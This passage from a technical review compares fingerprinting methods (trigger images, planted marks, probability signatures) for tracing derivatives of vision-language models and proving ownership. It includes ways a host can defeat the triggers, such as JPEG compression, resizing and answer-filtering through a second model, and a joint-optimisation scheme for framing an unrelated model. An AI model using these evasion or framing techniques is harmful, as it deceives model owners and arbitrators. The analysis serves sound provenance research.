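Such changes are much less of a problem for an investigator who can inspect the suspect model's internals, though the publisher of a trigger image usually can't. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared how strongly each layer's text tokens attend to the image. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their method identified all the quantised and merged derivatives and 94% of the pruned ones.

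### Noise and blur in the picture

A service may alter an image before passing it to its model, often for ordinary reasons such as saving bandwidth. PLA simulates only changes to the model's weights. Its copy of the model always receives the trigger exactly as the optimisation loop computed it, so the search does not favour patterns that survive compression, and any tolerance of image changes is a by-product.

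Wang and colleagues tested three image alterations on LoRA and fully fine-tuned derivatives of LLaVA-1.5, with the question "Detecting copyright." Random noise of up to 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 lowered the match rate by 17 to 28 percentage points. Two kinds of blur, each covering squares 5 pixels wide, lowered it by 8 to 18 points. The match rates were still between 31% and 60%.

Zhao and colleagues measured how PLA's triggers fail as noise increases, this time apparently on the original LLaVA-1.5. They used uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value up to a maximum $a$, and Gaussian noise. The two are easier to compare by their typical size, which for uniform noise is

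$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The next table converts both to brightness levels out of 255, assuming that the Gaussian figures are standard deviations.

| Noise | Typical size in levels | PLA match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.02 | 3 | 92% |
| Gaussian, 0.02 | 5 | 94% |
| Uniform, 0.04 | 6 | 88% |
| Uniform, 0.06 | 9 | 11% |
| Gaussian, 0.04 | 10 | 1% |
| Gaussian, 0.06 | 15 | 0% |

Nearly all the triggers survive noise of 6 levels, and nearly all fail at 9. Wang and colleagues used noise with a typical size of about 7 levels, so the moderate losses they report fit this result. Xia and colleagues tried only mild Gaussian noise with a maximum of 5, presumably in levels, and AGDI lost 3 to 6 points.

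The sudden drop suggests that the triggers all tolerate a similar amount of alteration, perhaps because the same procedure made them with the same budget. It also means a slightly stronger alteration can take the triggers from almost always working to almost always failing.

### Compression and resizing

In Zhao and colleagues' test on LLaVA-1.5, none of PLA's triggers worked after JPEG compression or resizing. Xia and colleagues found that AGDI's triggers kept about half to three quarters of their matches after these changes on five LoRA derivatives of the same model. They did not test PLA's triggers this way, so the two results do not contradict each other.

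| Change | Triggers | Model | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 85 | PLA | Original | 0% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | SIF | Original | 18% |
| JPEG, quality not stated | AGDI | Five derivatives | 32%, down from 53% |
| Resizing to 224 pixels | PLA | Original | 0% |
| Resizing to 224 pixels | SIF | Original | 23% |
| Resizing to 256 pixels | AGDI | Five derivatives | 36%, down from 53% |

LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures 336 pixels wide, so a smaller picture has to be enlarged, which doesn't restore the lost detail. Shrinking to 256 pixels keeps 58% of the pixels, and shrinking to 224 keeps 44%. The finest pattern that can survive repeats every 2.6 pixels at 256 and every 3 pixels at 224. This difference is small, but it could matter if the triggers fail as suddenly under resizing as they do under noise. The JPEG strengths can't be compared without the missing quality setting. AGDI's CLIP loss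 may also have made its triggers sturdier. The results therefore don't strictly contradict each other, and only testing both methods under identical changes would settle whether they do.

JPEG damages fine pixel changes because it saves space by discarding details that people barely notice. It first separates brightness from colour, and many programs then store the two colour channels at half the width and half the height. Each colour channel keeps a quarter of its values, so even before the main compression steps, the image has only about half as many values as the trigger search adjusted.

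JPEG then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step fixed for that pattern. With the standard brightness table at quality 85, the step is about 3 for the coarsest waves and 30 for the finest, so the finest waves are rounded to zero if their strength is below 15.

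Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCloak-JPEG*, explain why ordinary optimisation copes poorly with JPEG compression. If the search never compresses the image, it tends to put much of its change into fine patterns, where the pixel gradients are largest. Adding JPEG compression to the search does not help by itself, because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and so gives the search no direction to follow.

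The pattern of the damage matters as well as its size. At quality 85, rounding the brightness channel typically changes a pixel by at most about 6 levels, roughly the amount of random noise that 88% of PLA's triggers survived. In an early experiment with an image classifier, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016, *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*) took the change that JPEG had made to each image and scattered it randomly over the pixels. The scattered version did not undo the attack, but real compression often did.

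JPEG compression partly reversed only very faint attacks on the classifier. When an attack changed pixels by 1 level, the classifier's average confidence in its original label fell from about 60% to below 15%, and JPEG at quality 75 restored it to just over 40%. JPEG barely helped against changes of 5 or 10 levels. These results don't establish that trigger images, which use changes of up to 16 levels, would survive JPEG easily, because a trigger must produce one particular sentence, while the classifier attacks needed only a wrong label.

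JPEG compression can weaken an attack even at a high quality setting. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017), which studied classifiers, converting uncompressed images to JPEG at quality 100 caused the steepest drop in the attacks' success.

The blur results are harder to reconcile with PLA's complete failure. Averaging over squares 5 pixels wide removes most of the detail that shrinking a picture to 224 pixels removes, and some coarser detail too. Yet PLA kept at least 72% of its matches after this blur, on models that had also been fine-tuned. Perhaps Wang and colleagues blurred larger pictures, which the model then shrank, so the blur covered fewer pixels of the final input. Otherwise, the two groups' triggers must differ in some important way.

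A publisher can avoid accidental damage by sending the trigger in a lossless format at the model's own input size, although the service may still compress it on arrival. A more thorough solution is to include the alterations in the search:

$$\min_{x'}\max_{\Theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{L}(T(x');\Theta')\big]$$

Here $T$ is a randomly chosen alteration, such as resizing or JPEG compression at some quality, and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over these alterations. Fardin and colleagues get around the rounding problem by applying real rounding when they run the model but treating its slope as 1 when they compute gradients. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which attacks optimised through an approximation of JPEG kept working after compression.

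Choosing one alteration per round would add little computing time to PLA. However, the trigger image would have to overcome the resisting weights with fewer usable patterns and the same perturbation budget, so the publisher would probably need to lower the model learning rate and give up some resistance to fine-tuning.

### An irrelevant answer is easy to notice

Many services give their model standing instructions that affect its answers but aren't aimed at triggers. When Xia and colleagues told their LLaVA derivatives to act as a clinical psychologist or a technical interviewer, AGDI's average match rate fell only from 53% to 49% and 50%, respectively.

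A user who suspects an ownership test can look for exchanges that make no sense. PLA's questions do not stand out, as their perplexity averaged 47 in Zhao and colleagues' measurements, compared with 76 for ordinary user queries and 2,467 for Instructional Fingerprinting. But "CVPR conference" is an obviously odd answer to a question about a skier.

Zhao and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complete exchanges (picture, question and answer) and asked it to judge whether each was an ownership test. It flagged 86% of PLA's exchanges and 4% of SIF's, whose answers are ordinary descriptions with a hidden word pattern. The researchers told GPT-4.1 that the picture, question and answer are often unrelated in such tests, so the 86% applies to a user who knows what to look for, which is a reasonable assumption now that the method is public. They also mentioned subtly manipulated wording, but GPT-4.1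 still missed nearly all of SIF's exchanges.

They also tested an automatic filter that compares the suspect model's answer with one from an unrelated model and returns the unrelated model's answer if the two differ too much. Again, the only models they name for this test are the original ones, without fine-tuning.

| Original model | PLA with the filter | SIF with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7% | 86% |
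| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11% | 85% |

The filter works against PLA for the same reason that PLA rarely produces false matches. No unrelated model would give a well-chosen target answer, so an unrelated model's answer will always look different. Simulating fine-tuning better or making the image more robust would not change this. AGDI uses the same odd answers as PLA, so it should be just as vulnerable. SIF is not vulnerable because both models describe the same picture, and the evidence is in their choice of words.

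Fingerprints for text-only models have similar difficulties. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods against a host determined to evade them. Nine methods failed on 94% to 100% of queries, and the tenth failed on 65%.

However, filtering also flags some normal queries by mistake. Zhao and colleagues report a rate below 5%, but it could be much higher for a derivative with a specialised skill. The TikZ derivative responds to pictures with drawing code, while a general-purpose second model would usually respond with a description. The filter would therefore replace many of the answers customers were paying for, unless the user found a second model with the same skill.

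## What does a matching answer prove about ownership?

A good set of matches is strong evidence that a suspect model descends from a particular set of weights. It does not show who produced those weights, or whether the suspect model's maker had permission to use them. Even the evidence of descent depends on how rarely unrelated models give the target answer, which researchers have tested on only about ten models.

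### False matches on unrelated models

Wang and colleagues made triggers on LLaVA-1.5-7B, tested them on MiniGPT-4, Qwen2-VL, InternVL2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT, and report a match rate of 0% on all five. Xia and colleagues found no matches for PLA, the random noise attack or AGDI on four models. Wang and colleagues had also tested three of these, and the fourth was a vision version of Meta's Llama 3.

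Zhao and colleagues report the only false matches in these papers, at a rate of 0.5% for PLA on LLaVA-1.5-13B, the larger version of the original model. That is one match if they sent 200 queries, the size of their own trigger set. They found none on three other models. PLA triggers made on Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced no matches on four unrelated models, including the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The triggers had no effect on LLaVA-NeXT, although it comes from the developers of LLaVA-1.5 and shares the LLaVA name. A trigger therefore identifies a particular set of weights, so a publisher needs separate triggers for each size and version it releases. Triggers made on the 7B model would probably fail to detect a secretly fine-tuned copy of the 13B model.

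A harder test would use two models with a common ancestor. LLaVA-1.5-7B was built from Vicuna and the CLIP encoder, both of which anyone can download. If another team combined them and did its own vision training, many of its model's weights could be similar to LLaVA's even though the model wasn't derived from LLaVA. A match would then wrongly suggest that it was, when the common ancestor was Vicuna. The MiniCPM team's comparison in the Llama3-V dispute allowed for this by including other models built on Llama 3. Some of the unrelated models in the trigger tests also come in versions built on Vicuna, but the papers do not identify which versions they used.

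### How many matches are enough?

Zero matches in a finite test do not prove a rate of exactly zero. If an unrelated model gives the target answer with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no matches in 1,000 independent queries is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

so 1,000 queries without a match put the false match rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues do not say how many queries they sent to the unrelated models, but their main test used 1,000. The result on LLaVA-1.5-13B allows a higher rate. One match in 200 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%.

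A publisher can accuse a model with confidence even if most of its triggers fail, because the match rate on unrelated models is so low. For $n$ independent queries with match rate $p$, the chance of at least $k$ matches is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

The table applies this to two possible rules for making an accusation.

| True match rate | At least 3 matches in 20 queries | At least 5 matches in 100 queries |
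|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (upper bound for an unrelated model) | 0.003% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 8% | 56% |
| 13% (PLA on the public TikZ derivative) | 49% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 79% | Over 99.9% |
| 40% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |

Twenty queries are enough to identify a derivative that matches 40% of the time. For a derivative like TikZ, a 20-query test would miss the connection about half the time, while a 100-query test would almost always find it. The 100-query test also has a slightly lower risk of a false accusation, because it requires more matches.

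If the false match rate were 2.4% instead of 0.3%, an unrelated model would produce three or more matches in 20 queries about 1.2% of the time. That might be acceptable for a single suspect the publisher already had reason to investigate, but a publisher screening 1,000 services would wrongly accuse about 12. Requiring five matches lowers the risk to about 0.009% per service, and a derivative with a 40% match rate would still meet that threshold 95% of the time.

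### Why the queries are not independent

These probabilities assume that the queries are independent, but all the triggers come from the same original model and share a few target answers. Suppose an unrelated chatbot replies "I don't like it." whenever someone asks "Are you all right?" It would match every trigger built on that pair, which is a fifth of Wang and colleagues' set. If the publisher spread 20 queries evenly over the five pairs, the chatbot would produce four matches and be wrongly flagged under the three-match rule.

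The publisher can guard against this by requiring matches on several different pairs. It should also send the suspect the same questions with the unaltered photographs. If 8 of 20 trigger images produce the target answer and none of the 20 unaltered photographs do, the altered pixels are very likely responsible. If the alteration made no difference, all eight matches would fall in the trigger group only about 0.16% of the time:

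$$\binom{20}{8}\Big/\binom{40}{8} \approx 0.0016$$

This calculation does not require an estimate of the false match rate from other models. It shows that the suspect model reacts to the altered pixels, but an unrelated model could conceivably react to them too.

Querying the same unrelated models more times would not show how many unrelated models respond to the triggers, because five models without a match are still only five observations. If a share $s$ of all unrelated models responded, five chosen at random would all fail to respond with probability $(1-s)^5$, which is still 5% when $s$ is 45%. With ten models, the probability is 5% when $s$ is 26%.

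The true share is probably much lower, since Schaeffer and colleagues tried hard to make adversarial images that work across different vision-language models and mostly failed. A court or an arbitrator could still reasonably ask for a larger comparison, which would be easy to run. If 50 varied open models produced no matches, the bound would fall to about 6%. The publisher should include as many models as possible that share components with the original, since these are the most likely to produce false matches.

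### No matches does not mean no connection

A suspect model that never gives the target answer may still be a derivative. All of PLA's triggers failed on LlavaMix, an openly declared derivative. A service can also hide a match by compressing the picture or replacing odd answers.

Suppose that the publisher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a suspect is a derivative, and that a quarter of derivatives resist every trigger. If the other derivatives almost always produce at least one match, the probability after a long series of failures is

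$$\frac{0.5\times 0.25}{0.5\times 0.25+0.5} = 20\%$$

The failures make descent less likely but don't rule it out. The result depends heavily on the assumed quarter, and nobody knows the real share for commercial derivatives.

### Who made the original weights?

A publisher can make PLA's triggers after releasing a model, so anyone who downloads the weights can make them too. A stranger could make triggers on LLaVA-1.5, show that they work on a company's fine-tuned version, and claim that the company stole their model. The matches would be genuine, and the company's model would descend from LLaVA-1.5, but the stranger would not have created LLaVA-1.5.

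The matches may not show which of two models came first. An unlicensed user could make triggers on its own derivative and try them on the publisher's original. The two sets of weights are close together, so some of these triggers may well work. The experiments all make triggers on the original and test them on derivatives, but the method does not depend on that order.

A dated commitment would help with both problems. Before release, the publisher could compute a cryptographic hash of its weights and triggers. A hash is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the file, so the publisher can post it and keep the file secret. In a dispute, the publisher reveals the file and anyone can check it against the hash. Making working triggers requires the weights, so a commitment from before release shows that the claimant had the weights when the public did not. The claimant could still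 be an employee or a thief, but not someone who merely downloaded the model. PLA works equally well before or after release. For a model that is already public, the publisher would have to rely on upload histories and other dated records.

A commitment does not stop a dishonest accuser from preparing misleading triggers. Imagine that a company owns model A and wants to accuse the maker of model B, an independent model with public weights. It could search for pictures that produce the target answer on both:

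$$\min_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(x';\Theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(x';\Theta_B)$$

If the search succeeded, the pictures would look like ordinary triggers for A, and B would match them despite having no connection to A. An observer could detect this from the commitment's date only if it fell between B's release and the accusation, and even then would have to suspect a joint search. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024), which Zhao and colleagues cite in explaining their detection thresholds, studies false ownership claims more broadly.

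A neutral expert could avoid the problem by making new triggers. The expert would choose the photographs, questions and target answers, run PLA on model A alone, and then query the suspect. Because the search would not use B's weights, the triggers could not be tuned to B. Making 20 triggers would take roughly two hours on an H100. New questions would also get past a suspect that had learned to block the old ones.

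The expert should also report every query. With a false match rate of 0.3%, an accuser who made 1,000 triggers would get about three matches by chance, and could appear to have a perfect score by showing only those.

### Marks planted before release

A publisher that has not yet released its model can train a mark into the weights. Unlike PLA, a planted mark provides evidence of which version came first. The publisher's mark is present in both the released model and its derivatives. If a user later plants a rival mark, anyone can check that it is present in the user's version but absent from the released one. The publisher should still commit to its mark before release, since someone could search for an unusual input afterwards and pretend to have planted it.

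Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains the model to memorise question-and-answer pairs, is the simplest of the three methods considered here. The publisher only has to send the questions and read the replies, so the method needs no more access to the suspect model than PLA does. Wang and colleagues planted ten pairs, following the original method, because more would have harmed the model's performance. After full fine-tuning on paintings or molecule diagrams, none of the planted pairs worked. At the method's average match rate of 11% after full fine-tuning, ten independent queries would give three or more matches only about 9% of the time.

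Two methods from 2026 plant marks in the model's probabilities instead of its visible answers. They get much better results but usually need more information from the suspect model.

In *UMMF*, Zheng, Wang and Wan (2026) choose 100 captioned photographs and use another model to reword each caption. An ordinary vision-language model should assign about equal probability to the two versions. They train LLaVA-1.5 for one pass to make the original captions more probable and for one pass to make the reworded ones less probable. This gives the model an unusual bias towards the original wording.

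To look for that preference, the publisher needs the probability that the suspect assigns to every token of both captions. It takes the least probable 20% of the tokens in each caption and averages their negative log-probabilities. If $S(T)$ is this average for the original caption and $S(T')$ is the average for the rewritten one, the mark's strength is

$$\frac{S_{\text{suspect}}(T')-S_{\text{suspect}}(T)}{S_{\text{source}}(T')-S_{\text{source}}(T)}$$

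Dividing by the difference on the source model corrects for captions that are unusually easy or hard. Training to lower the probability of the rewritten caption contributes most to detection. Leaving it out reduces the detection rate on the V7W LoRA derivative from 87% to 72%, while leaving out the training on the original caption reduces it only to 83%.

The training changes the model's scores on six standard benchmarks by less than 3%. However, the publisher has nothing to measure if a service returns only text. The photographs also have to stay secret, or a user could train the preference away.

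In *Ghost in the Shell* (2026), Zheng, Wang and Wan introduce SALSF, a mark that leaves the model's most likely word unchanged. They choose 100 examples in which LLaVA-1.5 gives one noun a probability above 50%, such as "bird" for a photograph of a bird. For each example, a separate language model suggests synonyms, and they keep five that each have a probability below 0.1% in LLaVA. They then train LLaVA on these examples. For the bird photograph, it learns to keep the probability of "bird" the same and divide the rest among synonyms such as "fowl" and "avian".

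If "bird" has a probability of 80%, the training aims to give each of the five synonyms 4%. The publisher measures how much of the probability left over from "bird" goes to them:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{s}P(s)}{1-P(\text{bird})}$$

In this example, $R$ is below 2.5% in the unmarked model, and the training target is 100%. A derivative could lose half of the effect and still be easy to recognise.

The main test again requires token probabilities. If the service returns only text, the publisher can ask the same question many times and count how often a synonym appears. If the synonyms have a total probability of 20%, at least one should appear in 15 answers about 96% of the time, compared with at most 7% for the unmarked model. This works only if the service chooses words partly at random. A service that always picks the most likely word would answer "bird" every time, which is what the method is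 designed to show ordinary users.

Keeping the main word's probability fixed protects the model's normal abilities. When Zheng and colleagues dropped this restriction, the model's score on SEED-Bench, a test of image understanding, fell from 57.6% to 53.2%.

### Comparing the survival rates

The next table compares the four methods on derivatives of LLaVA-1.5 trained on the same six datasets.

| Method | What the publisher needs from the suspect | Change to the original model | Survival after LoRA | Survival after full fine-tuning |
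|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA | Text answers | None | 55% | 52% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Text answers | Memorises odd answers | 21% | 11% |
| UMMF | Probabilities of given captions | Prefers one wording of a caption | 77% | 81% |
| SALSF | Word probabilities, or many random samples | Raises the probability of rare synonyms | 87% | 85% |

The UMMF paper's results table lists an average of 82% after full fine-tuning, but the six entries average 81.3%. The difference does not affect the ranking.

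More importantly, the percentages measure different things. For PLA, a success means the model wrote a specific odd answer, which unrelated models almost never do. UMMF and SALSF set their thresholds to allow up to 5% false positives. If an unrelated model passed 5% of the tests, the publisher would need seven successes in 20 to keep the risk of a false accusation at 0.003%, which PLA achieves with three. At success rates around 80%, both methods would still reach seven easily. So their advantage is real if their false positive rates hold for new models, but it is smaller than it looks from the survival rates alone.

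For UMMF, this condition has little support so far. Zheng and colleagues set the threshold with 100 captions that they had not used for the mark, and they report no test on unrelated models. Both sets of captions come from Flickr30k, a public collection that an unrelated model may have trained on. Such a model might prefer the original wording in both sets, but the comparison captions should then cancel out most of the effect. SALSF's threshold comes from six unmarked models, which is closer to the evidence needed in an ownership dispute.

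Both papers also list PLA rates identical to those of Wang and colleagues on all twelve derivatives. They evidently reused the original figures, so their comparisons do not measure PLA on LLaVA-1.5 again. The UMMF paper does include PLA results for other original models, averaging 53% on IDEFICS2-8B and 54% on MiniGPT-4 after LoRA. The individual rates are all within 5 points of those for LLaVA-1.5 on the same datasets, which is far closer agreement than Xia and colleagues found between model families.

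Planted marks can also withstand some deliberate interference. Zheng and colleagues simulated a user adding 5,000 marks after the publisher had planted 100. The detection rate for the publisher's marks fell by at most 8 points. They acknowledge that someone could misuse such a method to falsely claim to own a model, which is another reason to record the mark before release.

### Evidence that does not depend on a trigger

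A publisher who has found some matches can look for supporting evidence with a different kind of test. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for text-only models that needs no planted mark. The publisher gives the suspect model ordinary problems in mathematics, coding and reasoning, then computes how probable each token of its answers would have been under the publisher's own model and under several unrelated open models. A small trained network compares the resulting patterns.

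The method needs only text from the suspect's service, because the publisher calculates the probabilities on models it already has. With the threshold set to allow 3% false positives, the method detected between 89% and 93% of the derivatives of three reasoning models, but only 54% of those of Llama-3.1-8B. Someone would have to adapt and test it for models that accept images as input.

This false positive rate is too high to support an accusation by itself, but the test could strengthen a case based on trigger images. The publisher could not multiply the two tests' error rates to get a combined rate, because a common ancestor might make two models look related in both tests.

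Zhao and colleagues describe their fingerprint as a first screening tool that is not enough for legal proof, and list training logs, dataset records and computing bills as stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues warn that a false positive could lead to an accusation against an independent developer, and recommend using their method only as supporting evidence.

Training records are especially useful because they can establish facts that a match cannot. The publisher's records can show that it trained the original weights, and the suspect's records can show where its training began. If both sets of records show that the suspect used the publisher's model, the remaining question is whether the publisher authorised that use. Moonshot, for example, said that Cursor's use of its model for Composer 2 was authorised.
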